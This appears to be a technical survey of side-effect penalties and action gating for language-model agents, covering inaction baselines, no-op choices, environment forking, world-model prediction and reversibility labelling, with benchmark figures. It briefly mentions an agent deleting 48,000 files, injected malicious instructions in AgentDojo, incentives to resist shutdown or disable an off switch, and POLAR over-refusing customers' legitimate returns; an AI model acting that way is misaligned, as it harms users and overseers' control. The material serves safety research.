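Here V_x measures how attainable option x is, for example the reachability of a state. If a scheduled job will destroy, in k steps, an option worth 1, the rollout value falls from 1 to 1 − γ^k, so the penalty for that option is γ^k. With γ = 0.99 and one step per hour, a midnight job scheduled at 10:00 is 14 steps away and the penalty is 0.87. With the same γ and one step per minute, the job is 840 steps away and the penalty is about 0.0002, so the designer's choice of step length nearly removes the same deletion from the score.

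Rollouts in which the agent does nothing can penalize the first step of a sensible plan. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and, in the rollout, can't prepare its landing. In the shop, the agent's first command closes the order page. If the agent does nothing afterwards, the page stays closed for good, so that command gets the penalty for abandoning the shop. Lindner and colleagues propose letting the agent follow its current policy in the rollout. Closing the page would then add little penalty, provided that the agent really does reopen it. But if the session crashes or the user stops the agent before it reopens the page, the no-action rollout was the accurate forecast.

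Even with rollouts, stepwise inaction handles temporary changes badly, as the paused backup shows. Assume that being able to restore today's data tomorrow is one option worth 1, with no discounting. Pausing the backup adds a penalty of 1, because no backup runs in the rollout. After that, the missing backup is the default. If the agent leaves the backup paused, the total penalty stays at 1. If it resumes the backup, the total rises to 2, because AUP penalises gains as well as losses. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, the penalty at the end of the session is 1 if the backup is still paused and 0 if the agent has resumed it.

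Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise inaction baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door, so in 2020 they recommended a baseline of inaction from the start, although their 2018 paper had favoured stepwise inaction. They would use the task reward to prevent the harmful kind of offsetting. For example, an agent moving a shop's records to a new server would earn a reward for every step at which the records are there, instead of a single reward for moving them.

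Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects of the finished state. Some tasks also have no finished state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest drawing a causal graph, protecting whatever follows from the goal, and letting the agent undo everything else. The pause in backups does not follow from having the records on the new server, so the agent could freely resume them. They leave the problem open for tasks without a distinct goal state.

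A compromise from Naiff and Goel is probably easier to use. The agent commits to a plan for a fixed number of steps, and the operator compares the plan with inaction from the moment the plan starts. If the plan covers one migration, the agent has a reason to resume the backup before the plan ends and no reason to reverse last month's migration. The comparison still misses effects that appear after the plan ends, so the operator needs a rollout at that point.

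### What counts as a no-op for a language-model agent

Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. For a language-model agent, several kinds of output could count as doing nothing.

Suppose that at 10:00 the agent considers deleting the originals of records it has already copied. The designer uses three auxiliary tasks: looking up a customer's history, going back to the old server, and reopening the shop on the new one. After the deletion, it can still do the first and third but not the second, so the values are 1, 0 and 1. The table compares these, without scaling, with the values after five versions of doing nothing.

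| Version of doing nothing | What we assume happens next | Look up, go back, reopen | Penalty on all changes (AUP) | Penalty on losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty call | The agent can continue at the next step | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ending the turn | The session closes for good | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Asking the user | The user approves the deletion half the time | 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Refusing | The user leaves the agent with read access only | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
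| Minimal version of the task | A short script finishes the move and deletes the old copies | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same deletion scores anywhere from 0 to 2. The empty call is closest to the original definition, and Naiff and Goel name an empty string as a possible no-op. However, its effect depends on the program that handles the model's replies. Many programs end the turn when a reply contains no command, and then the second row applies. The shell command `true`, which does nothing and reports success, avoids this.

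Ending the turn is a poor no-op for both penalties. If the agent can do nothing once the session closes, the relative reachability penalty is zero for every action, however destructive. Under AUP, every ability the agent keeps counts as a gain. AUP also usually divides by the total attainable utility after the no-op, which is zero here, so the penalty is undefined. Closing a session can also stop background processes that the agent started, such as one that is still copying records.

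Asking the user a question changes what happens next, because the user answers it. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) measured what follows a question in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. The researchers copied the environment at 1,036 decision points and tried each available kind of action from the same point: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change, and making an irreversible one. After that step, the same model continued without restrictions. The environment accepted an irreversible action without the required authorisation in 4.3% of the runs that began with a question and 3.7% of those that began with an irreversible change. This is no evidence that asking is riskier, since only 218 runs began with an irreversible change, compared with 1,028 that began with a question. But asking did not guarantee a harmless outcome. It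 also takes up the user's time, and the researchers lower an action's score for each interaction.

After a refusal, the outcome depends on what people do without the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the world without an agent its own transition rule, distinct from every action the agent can take. In the paper's grid example, people continue to improve the world when nobody deploys an agent, and this accounts for about 3.7 of the baseline's total value of 7.8. In the shop, the records stay where they are if the agent is idle but still assigned to the migration, whereas an engineer may do the migration by hand that afternoon if the shop never uses an agent.

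A minimal version of the task is a sensible baseline when any solution has to change something. Overman and Bayati, for example, use a minimal software patch as their baseline action. The penalty then measures only what the agent does beyond the minimum, so any damage that the minimal version also does is not penalized, as in the last row of the table.

### When stopping does harm

All the inaction baselines face the objection that stopping can do damage, as it does for the car on the winding road. Lindner and colleagues add that inaction from the start is no safer if the agent takes over from a human driver, because the car is already moving.

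The half-finished migration has the same problem. If the agent stops at 10:00, the order page stays closed, no backup runs and the records are split between two servers. Under stepwise inaction, the agent incurs no penalty for stopping. It also incurs no penalty for breaking the order page's payment form if taking an order is the only auxiliary task that uses the form, because nobody could place an order anyway.

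Krakovna and colleagues reply that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, not a safe course of action. A bad default outcome is not a side effect, because the agent did not cause it.

This reply works for inaction from the start. If the agent had never begun, the order page would be open, so the closed page counts as the agent's effect. The reply doesn't work for stepwise or future inaction, because by 10:00 the default includes damage the agent caused. If the agent inherits a half-finished migration from a colleague, the reply works again, because the agent didn't cause the page to close, and the task reward has to motivate it to reopen the page.

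Medicine has a similar problem, since whether a treatment harmed a patient depends on what the doctor would otherwise have done, which might be nothing, a placebo or another drug. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) therefore defines harm relative to a chosen default action, and shows that using one default for every situation can give counterintuitive verdicts. For software, this suggests choosing the default task by task. A database team could write a stop routine that finishes the current batch, resumes the backup and reopens the order page on the old server. If the operator would run this routine whenever the agent stopped, it is both the default and reasonably safe. Lindner and colleagues warn that designing safe baselines from expert knowledge takes time and isn't always possible.

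### Picking a baseline

The published comparisons of these baselines used small grid games, so the following procedure is a proposal based on their results.

1. Find out who else changes the environment. If only the agent does, as in a private copy of a project, a saved starting state is enough and needs no prediction.
2. Otherwise, judge each task as a whole against inaction from the start of that task, and exempt the changes the user asked for. This makes the agent responsible for temporary changes without giving it a reason to undo older work.
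3. To judge single commands during the task, use stepwise inaction with rollouts that run past the last job in the schedule.
4. Write down the exact no-op, such as `true`, and check what the surrounding program does with it. If stopping halfway would do harm, use a tested stop routine instead.
5. Before giving the agent any work, connect it to a copy of the environment without a task, replay some of the colleagues' changes, and check that it has nothing to gain by acting.

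Some kinds of behaviour suggest that the designer picked the wrong baseline or no-op:

| What the operator sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The agent acts although it has no task | Starting-state baseline in an environment that others change |
| The agent reverses its work after finishing | Inaction from the start, with a single reward for completion |
| Temporary changes stay in place | Stepwise inaction |
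| Destructive commands get no penalty | The default already includes the damage, or the no-op ends the session |
| The agent stops halfway through a procedure | A no-op that does harm but costs nothing |
| Even listing files gets a high penalty | A comparison of single runs in a system that is sensitive to timing |

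## Producing the futures to compare: copied environments and predicted ones

Every inaction baseline compares two futures, one in which the agent runs a command and one in which it does nothing. At least one of them will never happen, so the operator has to produce it artificially. The operator can run each future in its own copy of the environment, or use a language model to predict what would happen.

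### Forking the environment

A fork is a copy of a running environment that the operator can change without touching the original. Take the earlier example of `git clean -fd`, which deletes the only copy of a database password. The program that runs the agent's commands can score this one before it reaches the real project:

1. Wait until no command is half finished, then make two forks.
2. Run `git clean -fd` in the first fork and the no-op `true` in the second.
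3. Let both forks run without the agent for as long as the baseline requires.
4. Try the auxiliary tasks in each fork: building the program, running its tests and connecting to the test database.
5. Compare the results and discard the forks.

Only the connection to the database fails, and only in the first fork, so the penalty is 1/3.

Trying a task also changes the fork. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, point out that running a project's tests leaves caches and temporary files behind. Each task should therefore start from a fresh copy of each future. Three tasks in two futures need six copies, and more if results vary from run to run.

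### What forking systems copy, and how fast

Current systems fork environments with copy-on-write, because copying a whole disk before every command would take too long. The forks share all data at first, and the system duplicates a piece of data only when one fork changes it. This avoids a lot of copying because a single command changes little. Dong and colleagues found that an average step in software repair tasks changed 12.2% of the memory of running processes and about 0.005% of the files.

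Three systems from 2026 copy different parts of the environment. BranchFS (Wang and Zheng, 2026, *Fork, Explore, Commit*) copies only files. DeltaBox also copies running processes and their memory. The system in *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies everything inside a container, including the network connections between its programs. The developers wanted agents to try several solutions and keep the best one. Computing an impact penalty requires the same copying operation.

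| System | What it copies | Time per copy | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BranchFS (February) | Files in the workspace | About 0.3 ms, for 100 files or 10,000 | No administrator rights |
| DeltaBox (May) | Files in the project folder, processes, memory | 0.55 to 5.1 ms | An added kernel module |
| TimeTravelContainer (November) | Files, processes, memory, internal network | 1.03 s for a 5 GB session, 3.01 s for 8.8 GB | No administrator rights |

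The times come from different workloads and machines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The sessions in the last row ran a chip-design program. Saving a session to disk and loading it into a new process took 86.5 seconds for the smaller session and 185.7 seconds for the larger. Sharing also saves memory. Six copies of the smaller session needed 12.2 GB after each had done some work, compared with 27.9 GB for six separate sessions.

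Forking adds little to an agent's running time. DeltaBox takes about 11 ms to save the environment and about 2 ms to return to a saved point, while Wang and Zheng put one call to a language model at 0.1 to 10 seconds. DeltaBox can also save the environment while the agent waits for the model's reply.

Whether a fork includes memory can change the score. Suppose a command stops a program that holds unsaved work in memory. The files are the same in both futures, so BranchFS would show no loss. Wang and Zheng have designed an extension to Linux that would fork memory too, but they have not built it.

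In the password example, if a test server read the password before `git clean` deleted it, the server still has it in memory and can still reach the database. A fork that includes memory reproduces this, so the operator has to restart the server in both forks to detect the loss of the password.

### When a fork leaks

The penalty is wrong if the forks share something that the command changes. DeltaBox runs its forks inside one virtual machine, where they share all files outside the project folder. If a command in one fork deletes a login key from the home folder, the key disappears from the other fork too. There is then no difference between the forks, so the penalty is 0, even though the key is gone and DeltaBox cannot restore it.

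BranchFS has a similar gap. If a link inside the workspace points to an absolute path outside it, the link leads to the original files, not to copies. The agent that deleted 48,000 files did so by following links of this kind on Windows. Under BranchFS, a command that followed such a link could delete the real files during the test meant to prevent that.

Running each future in a separate virtual machine closes both gaps on the machine itself. Dong and colleagues measured two sandboxes that work this way, E2B and CubeSandbox. E2B took an average of 1.07 seconds to save a machine and 0.42 seconds to restore it, while CubeSandbox took 0.84 and 0.64 seconds. Both are slower than DeltaBox but still fast enough to use before a risky command. No fork contains effects on remote systems, so an email sent from a fork still goes to its recipient.

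Running the forks can take much longer than creating them. A fork runs no faster than the original, so a rollout that starts at 10:00 takes 14 hours to reach a job scheduled for midnight, unless the operator sets the clocks in both forks forward. Nobody else is working in the forks, so the operator also has to replay other people's changes in both.

Once the command has passed, the operator can run it again on the original or keep the fork in which it has already run. BranchFS supports the second option by applying a fork's file changes to the original in one step, which takes under 1 ms for small changes. The operator then gets exactly the result that the penalty scored. However, the original is read-only while any fork of it exists, so even the do-nothing future needs its own fork, and colleagues cannot save their work to the original until the comparison is over.

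### Comparing two forks in which the agent does nothing

Clocks, random numbers and small differences in timing can make two forks differ even if the agent does nothing in either. Comparing one action fork with one no-action fork would count these differences as effects of the action.

The operator can measure this noise by making a second no-action fork and comparing the two no-action forks first. This step is a proposal, but an example shows why a penalty needs it. Suppose the project's tests pass 90% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the agent. After a harmless command, the action fork and the no-action fork disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of comparisons. AUP takes the absolute value of every difference, so disagreements in opposite directions do not cancel, and the harmless command gets an average penalty of 0.18 for this task. Two no-action forks also disagree 18% of the time, so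 the operator can conclude that the whole penalty is noise.

A better score compares success rates over several runs, as Lindner and colleagues suggest. The difference is then 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for the harmless command and 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 for a command that breaks the tests.

For files and database rows, the operator can note which fields differ between the two no-action forks and stop comparing their exact values. The operator should still check that these fields are present, because deleting a log is a side effect even though the times it records differ between any two forks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a suitable rule for a different purpose, grading predictions of what a computer will return. File contents and the results of calculations must match exactly, while a time or a process number only needs the right format and a plausible value. Under this rule, process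 number 42731 matches 18204, but a missing log does not match an existing one.

Forking memory removes some of the noise. The state of a program's random number generator is usually part of its memory, so two forks draw the same numbers as long as they follow the same steps. This partly allows both futures to be compared under the same chance events, which Krakovna and colleagues knew how to do only in simulators. The forks can still diverge because of timing or random numbers supplied by the operating system.

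### Predicting the future with a language model

Some environments are too large or too restricted to copy. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) describes company workspaces with millions of records, where privacy and access rules can forbid a copy even if there is room for one. The alternative is a language world model, which is a language model that predicts what an environment would return if an agent took an action.

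Zuo and colleagues trained two of these models on more than 10 million recorded sessions in shells, websites, phone apps and other environments. Each model receives a description of the environment, the commands and outputs so far, and the next command. It generates reasoning about the command's effects, then a predicted output. For a longer rollout, a program adds each predicted output to the record before prompting the model for the next one, so later predictions depend on earlier ones.

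In a test on 2,170 samples, a separate language model graded each prediction against the real output on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The larger of the two prediction models averaged 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. It scored 57.7 on terminal sessions but only 37.8 on web searches, whose results depend on facts the model may not have learned.

These grades are hard to translate into an error rate, but Zuo and colleagues also counted correct predictions. They ran a smaller model as an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of shell tasks, and picked out the turns in which its reasoning stated what it expected to happen. The expectation matched the real output in 69.9% of these turns before the model was trained to predict environments, and in 78.3% afterwards. These figures cover only commands the model chose itself and turns in which it volunteered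 a prediction, so a separate model that had to predict the output of every command could do better or worse.

If errors were independent, 78.3% accuracy per step would leave about 9% of ten-step rollouts free of error (0.783^10 ≈ 0.087), and 69.9% would leave about 3%. Real errors are not independent. One early mistake can cause several later ones, but mistakes may also cluster in difficult sessions, which would leave more of the other rollouts free of error.

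A rollout with errors can still give the right penalty. The penalty depends on which tasks succeed in each future, so a wrong version number in an output usually makes no difference. An error that affects both futures equally cancels out. In the password example, the model could be wrong in two ways:

| What the model predicts | Tasks possible after the command | Tasks possible after doing nothing | Tasks lost |
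|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correctly | Build, test | Build, test, connect | 1 |
| Wrongly, that the tests fail in both futures | Build | Build, connect | 1 |
| Wrongly, that the password survives | Build, test, connect | Build, test, connect | 0 |

Conversely, a perfect prediction of the output can be useless. If `git clean` runs with its quiet option, a model can correctly predict an empty output without revealing anything about the password. The operator has to ask the model to predict more than the command's output, such as the result of a later attempt to connect to the database.

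The way developers prepare training data may also leave such models weak at predicting what happens when the agent does nothing. Zuo and colleagues removed turns in which the agent only paused. For websites, phones and desktops, they also removed turns in which nothing changed, because training on these leads a model to copy the previous state whatever the agent does. A no-action rollout consists largely of such turns.

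### Predicting the effects of actions that nobody took

A penalty depends partly on the result of a command that nobody ran, which records of past sessions don't contain. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) used Diplomacy to test how well models predict results of this kind. In this board game, seven players write secret orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect together. A program that implements the rules can work out the next board for any set of orders, so the researchers could replace one player's orders with orders the player never gave and check what the models predicted.

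In some cases, the new orders led to the same board as the old ones, so any predicted difference was a false alarm. In an impact penalty, such an error would penalise a harmless action. The table also gives an accuracy score for predicted changes to the board, which reaches 100 if the model predicts every change and no others.

| Model | False alarms, knowing one player's orders | False alarms, knowing all orders | Accuracy, knowing one player's orders | Accuracy, knowing all orders |
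|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on game records | 51.5% | 33.1% | 44.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on game records | 59.6% | 29.4% | 44.3 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna, no extra training | 45.9% | 89.7% | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| GPT-6-Sol, no extra training | 40.4% | 83.3% | 56.5 | 57.9 |

A model given only one player's orders has to predict those of the other six. If it predicts different orders for them in the two futures, it will show a difference that the player did not cause. The two small models trained on game records did much better when given everyone's orders. The GPT-6 models did not, and their false alarms roughly doubled, so the other players' orders seem to help only a model that has learned how orders combine.

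Knowing every player's orders also mattered over several turns. When Qwen3-8B predicted five turns ahead from its own predictions, its accuracy score for the whole board was 94.1 with all players' orders and 55.4 with only one player's.

Ni and colleagues also used trading records from Polymarket, a market for bets on future events. Knowing the other traders' orders improved predictions substantially when the agent was idle, but barely when it had just placed a large order. In a shared environment, the future in which the agent does nothing can therefore be harder to predict than the one in which it acts.

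This is a problem for the shop in the earlier example, because nobody knows what the staff will do in the next hour. The operator can at least assume one plausible list of changes by the staff, use it in both predicted futures, and repeat the comparison with other lists. This prevents false differences caused by assuming different staff changes in each future, but it does not correct mistakes about how the shop's software would respond.

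Searching for the command with the lowest predicted penalty creates another bias, because the search tends to favor commands whose harm the model underestimates. A similar effect appeared in Diplomacy, where an agent used a model to choose the best of up to ten candidate sets of orders. When the model was given only the agent's own orders, the predicted gain grew with the number of candidates, but the real gain did not.

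### Inspecting the environment before predicting

Many prediction errors come from missing facts, so Li and colleagues let the world model look facts up. Before it predicts the result of a command, it can send up to six read-only requests to the real environment, for example to open a file or query a database. It can also run a short program to produce the exact output instead of reproducing a long document from memory.

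Each answer can determine what the model should look up next. For example, the model may need a customer's record to find the account, the account to find the policy that applies, and the policy to find the exception that decides the outcome. Li and colleagues prove that choosing each request after reading the previous answer saves many requests. If the relevant fact lies at the end of a chain of three lookups, with ten possible directions at each, a model that reads step by step needs at most four requests. If the fact is also ten bits long, a method that must choose all its requests in advance needs at least 800 to keep the error rate at 10%.

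They tested the method on simulated customer service, everyday apps and office work. A model proposed several ways to do a task, predicted the result of each, and chose one to carry out. The chosen plans succeeded 40.07 percentage points more often than when a model predicted each result from a single prompt, and 12.36 points more often than with the smaller of the two world models by Zuo and colleagues. These figures measure how often the chosen plans succeeded, not how accurate the predictions were, so they do not show how often the model would predict a side effect.

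The method suits the case of the 48,000 files well, since one read-only listing could have shown that the folders were pointers to live data. It helps less in long rollouts, because the requests show only the current state of the real environment, and the model still has to work out what its earlier imagined commands would have changed. The operator also has to check that each permitted request is read-only, because opening an email, for example, can mark it as read.

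### Who should run the comparison

An operator could give the agent a simulator and let the agent decide when to use it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) reported that this worked poorly. The researchers tested nine models on four kinds of tasks, including moving a robot arm and solving box-pushing puzzles. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

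Average success nevertheless fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Models used the simulator in anywhere from 7% to nearly 100% of tasks, and some rarely used it in a separate test with questions about images. Success was lower when agents ran more simulations, often because they kept replanning without acting. Requiring agents to simulate every action made the results even worse.

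The models in this study are at least a year old, and newer ones may use a simulator more sensibly. But an impact penalty does not have to rely on the agent to decide whether a simulation is worthwhile or what its result means. The program that executes the agent's commands can make the forks, run the auxiliary tasks and calculate the difference before each command.

### Choosing between copying and predicting

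The table turns these results into a proposal for choosing a method.

| Situation | Method | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A private project whose state is all in files | Copy the files | Check for links that lead outside the copy |
| Running programs hold important data | Copy files and memory | Restart the programs in both futures to find delayed losses |
| The command may change files anywhere on the machine | Copy the whole virtual machine | Allow a second or more per copy |
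| A shared workspace that the operator may read but not copy | Predict after read-only inspection | Ask about later tasks, not only the command's output |
| A system that the operator can neither copy nor inspect, but whose behaviour is well documented | Predict from the description alone | Treat a low penalty as weak evidence of safety |
| The result depends on what other people do next | Neither works reliably | Assume the same responses in both futures, and try several sets |
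| A payment, or a message to a person | Neither works | Do not test it from a fork, because the effect would be real |

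## Estimating whether a command can be undone

Relative reachability compares how easily the agent can reach each possible state. One of the values it uses, R(c; b), measures how easily the agent can reach the baseline state b after a command has led to state c. If nobody else is changing the environment, b is the state before the command. R(c; b) is easier to estimate than the other values because there is only one target state, and the operator knows what it looks like.

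It also sets a limit on the whole penalty. An agent that can return to b can go on from there to anything it could have reached from b. For every state s, therefore:

R(c; s) ≥ R(c; b) × R(b; s)

Each state's lost reachability is then at most 1 − R(c; b). The penalty is the average of these losses, so it is also at most 1 − R(c; b). In the crate example, the agent can undo the push to the right in one step, so R(c; b) is 0.9 and the penalty cannot exceed 0.1. The actual penalty was 0.07. With γ = 0.99, a command that the agent can undo in three steps has a penalty of at most 0.03.

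The limit is useful only when the agent can undo the command. If it can't, the penalty could be close to 0 or close to 1, so an estimate of reversibility can justify allowing a command but can't measure the harm of an irreversible one. The limit also covers only losses. An agent that reversibly disables its off switch has lost nothing, but AUP would still penalise the gain.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of reversibility to two older fields. In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. In reinforcement learning, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) estimated reversibility by training a network to judge which of two observations came first. If the network can reliably tell, the change between them is probably hard to reverse, as with a glass that is whole in one image and broken in the other. This method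 needs a lot of recorded experience in one environment, and it can rate an action as hard to reverse only because people rarely reverse it. For example, people install programs more often than they remove them, although removing them is easy.

### Labelling tools in advance

A language-model agent uses the least computation when it looks up whether a command can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines five classes and assigns one to each tool in a public registry.

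| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Example from the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing | Act | Show the changes staged in Git |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the prior state itself | Act, then tell the user | Make a Git commit |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | Create a database table |
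| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Reset Git's staging area |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without approval | Run a query that changes a database |

A call has to meet three conditions to count as R1. Somebody must have recorded the prior state in full, the agent must have the authority to restore it without help, and outsiders must not have seen the change or acted on it. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the others.

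Many tools do different things depending on their arguments, so each tool starts with the class of its broadest effect, and rules lower the class for particular arguments. For example, a file editor's preview mode can be R0, although a real edit is not. Waghmare and Sufi advise that such a rule should match one specific harmless form, not just check that alarming words are absent. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads, but it may call a function that writes. A tool that the registry doesn't cover counts as R4 unless the operator trusts the tool's own labels.

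An operator can also lower a call to R1 by saving the prior state first. If the save fails, the call keeps its original class. A backup can't lower the class of a disclosure, because whoever read the information still knows it. *Small agents should know what their tools do*, which sorts tools into four kinds of effect, likewise counts sending an email as destructive, even though the mailbox only gains a message.

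Correct reversibility labels can save an agent a lot of work. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) simulated users who changed their minds halfway through a task, just after the agent had taken an action it could compensate for but not undo. One agent used the labels to undo only the steps from the first conflict onwards, and discarded 0.78 steps per run. Another reversed everything and started again, discarding 11.41 steps per run. Their results were about equally good, scoring 3.07 and 3.17 respectively on a five-point scale. The benchmark supplied the labels, so the experiment did not test whether anyone can produce correct ones.

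### How far the labels agree

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers. It classifies 333 tools as R0 (changes nothing) and 115 as R4 (irreversible), so R4 contains more than half of the 203 tools that change anything.

The protocol has its own hints, which mark a tool as read-only, destructive or "open-world" (dealing with outside systems). Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the two, and 118 of the resulting classes differed from the registry's. The hints gave a higher class for 85 of these tools and a lower one for 33. The 118 include all 13 comparable tools that the registry classes as R2, because no combination of hints means "compensable". The differences would often change whether an agent needs approval. For 20 tools, the agent would need approval under the registry but not under the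 hints, and ten of these are marked read-only by the hints but irreversible by the registry. For another 41, it would need approval only under the hints. A census of 98,291 tools by Trofimov and Novikov, cited in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, also found the hints common but too coarse.

The registry isn't a reliable standard either. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with the help of AI, and Sufi then reviewed 150 tools, leaving two unrated for lack of evidence. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry. The paper's full results show where the disagreement lies:

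| Class in the registry | Tools rated | Same class after review | Higher class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

Labels matched in 85% of cases for the two extreme classes but only 21% for the three middle classes. The sample overrepresented tools from the middle classes. If the same rates held across the registry, about 74% of labels would match.

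The R1 row is the most worrying, because R1 is the class that lets an agent change things without asking, and the review moved all but one of its tools to a higher class. The reviewer is a co-author and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148, so these ratings are not independent evidence of the right answer, but they show that the definitions leave room for interpretation. The disagreements were about whether an outsider might notice the change, who would have to carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for possible failures. Even for a Git commit, a textbook case of R1, the documented undo doesn't fully restore an unfinished merge.

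### Do the classes change what an agent has to ask?

Waghmare and Sufi also applied the classes to 2,158 recorded agent runs. About half came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in data the agent reads, and the rest from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. They counted how often each policy would have stopped the agent to ask for approval. They also checked whether each policy would have stopped the action responsible for a successful attack, in the 29 runs where they could identify that action.

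| Policy | Approvals in 1,209 runs without an attack | Successful runs without an attack that needed no approval, of 770 | Attack actions stopped, of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity calls | 1,087 | 312 | 9 |
| Ask before any call that changes something | 1,895 | 118 | 18 |
| Reversibility classes with a session guard | 1,904 | 119 | 29 |
| The same, with web visits treated as ordinary reads | 1,891 | 119 | 18 |

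The session guard moves a call to R4 if the agent has already read data and the call could send data to an unapproved destination. The guard accounts for all 11 extra attacks stopped, because in those cases the agent could have leaked data by visiting a web page. When web visits were treated as ordinary reads, the five classes stopped the agent almost exactly as often as a simple rule about reading and writing.

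In these tasks, distinguishing degrees of reversibility saved the user almost no interruptions, probably because most changes were R2 or above, where the policy requires asking the user anyway. The recordings all come from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and are fixed, whereas a live agent might have acted differently after a refusal. The result could differ for a coding agent that mostly edits files under version control.

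The simple rule is still a good first filter. *SABER* (Cuadron Lafuente, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed customer-service runs and found that each wrong step in a call that changes something cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. A 92% cut in the odds would lower a 75% chance of success to about 19%. Wrong steps in other calls had little or no effect.

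Web pages don't mark which buttons are destructive, so even this filter involves guessing. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) treats a click on a button as potentially destructive unless its label is something like "back" or "search", and treats links as safe. After the click, it checks the request the browser sent. A GET request normally only fetches data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something on the server. The request is more informative than the label, but it can be checked only after any change has been made.

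### Searching for an inverse

Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, works out a possible way to undo each tool call. For each tool that changes something, a person records which of five relations apply and gives each one a weight w between 0 and 1 to express confidence in the entry.

| Relation | Score of the step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the call | w | None among the airline tools |
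| The agent can reverse the call while a condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the bags on a reservation |
| Another action compensates for the call, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) | Changing flights, which may cost a price difference |
| The call uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | Spending a single-use certificate |
| The call affects someone outside the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate to a customer |

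When the agent proposes one or more calls, POLAR rebuilds the current state from the database and the calls so far. It then works from the last proposed call to the first, looking for a relation that would undo each one. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR rejects the proposal if that score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a way to undo every call.

Suppose the agent wants to change a customer's bags and flights. The bag change scores 0.99. If the author gave the flight change a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.3, it scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The sequence therefore scores 0.63, and POLAR refuses it.

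Scoring by the weakest step makes a refusal easy to explain, because POLAR can identify the step responsible. As an impact penalty, though, the score ignores the number of changes, just as the simple return-to-baseline check does. Ten changes that score 0.81 each pass as easily as one. POLAR does add up the losses along each recovery path, which a penalty would need, but it uses the sum only to choose between paths.

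POLAR's proposed way of undoing a call is also only a hypothesis, because POLAR does not simulate the state after the call or test the inverse. A mistake in the relations therefore leads directly to a wrong score. However, POLAR needs no language model at decision time, and anyone can inspect the relations behind a refusal.

### What POLAR's results show

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six agent models and three kinds of customer service, with 150 runs for each combination. They measured the average task reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

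| Tasks | Models that did better with POLAR | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | −0.12 to +0.18 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | −0.06 to +0.05 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | −0.24 to +0.03 |

POLAR helped in 8 of 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the four weaker agents gained 0.11 to 0.18 in reward, while the two strongest lost reward. Some runs had crashed. When Kang and colleagues compared only the task attempts that finished both with and without POLAR, the four gains ranged from 0.07 to 0.14, and the smallest could be due to chance.

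The retail losses probably come from POLAR refusing what customers wanted. The calls it blocked most often were returns and exchanges of delivered orders, which score 0 because they have effects outside the system. A customer who asks to return an order wants that effect. A reversibility score doesn't separate intended changes from side effects, so, as with the omelette, a large enough task reward must be able to outweigh a low score. A fixed refusal threshold doesn't weigh the score against the reward.

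An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the system, also casts doubt on the airline gains. No airline tool exactly reverses another, so when Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses, POLAR refused nearly every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of experiments. The uncertainty ranges overlap and each version had its own baseline runs, so refusing nearly every change was not necessarily better. But the experiment gives no evidence that searching for an inverse helped. A wrong change does so much damage in these tasks that a weak agent may do better when something stops it from making changes.

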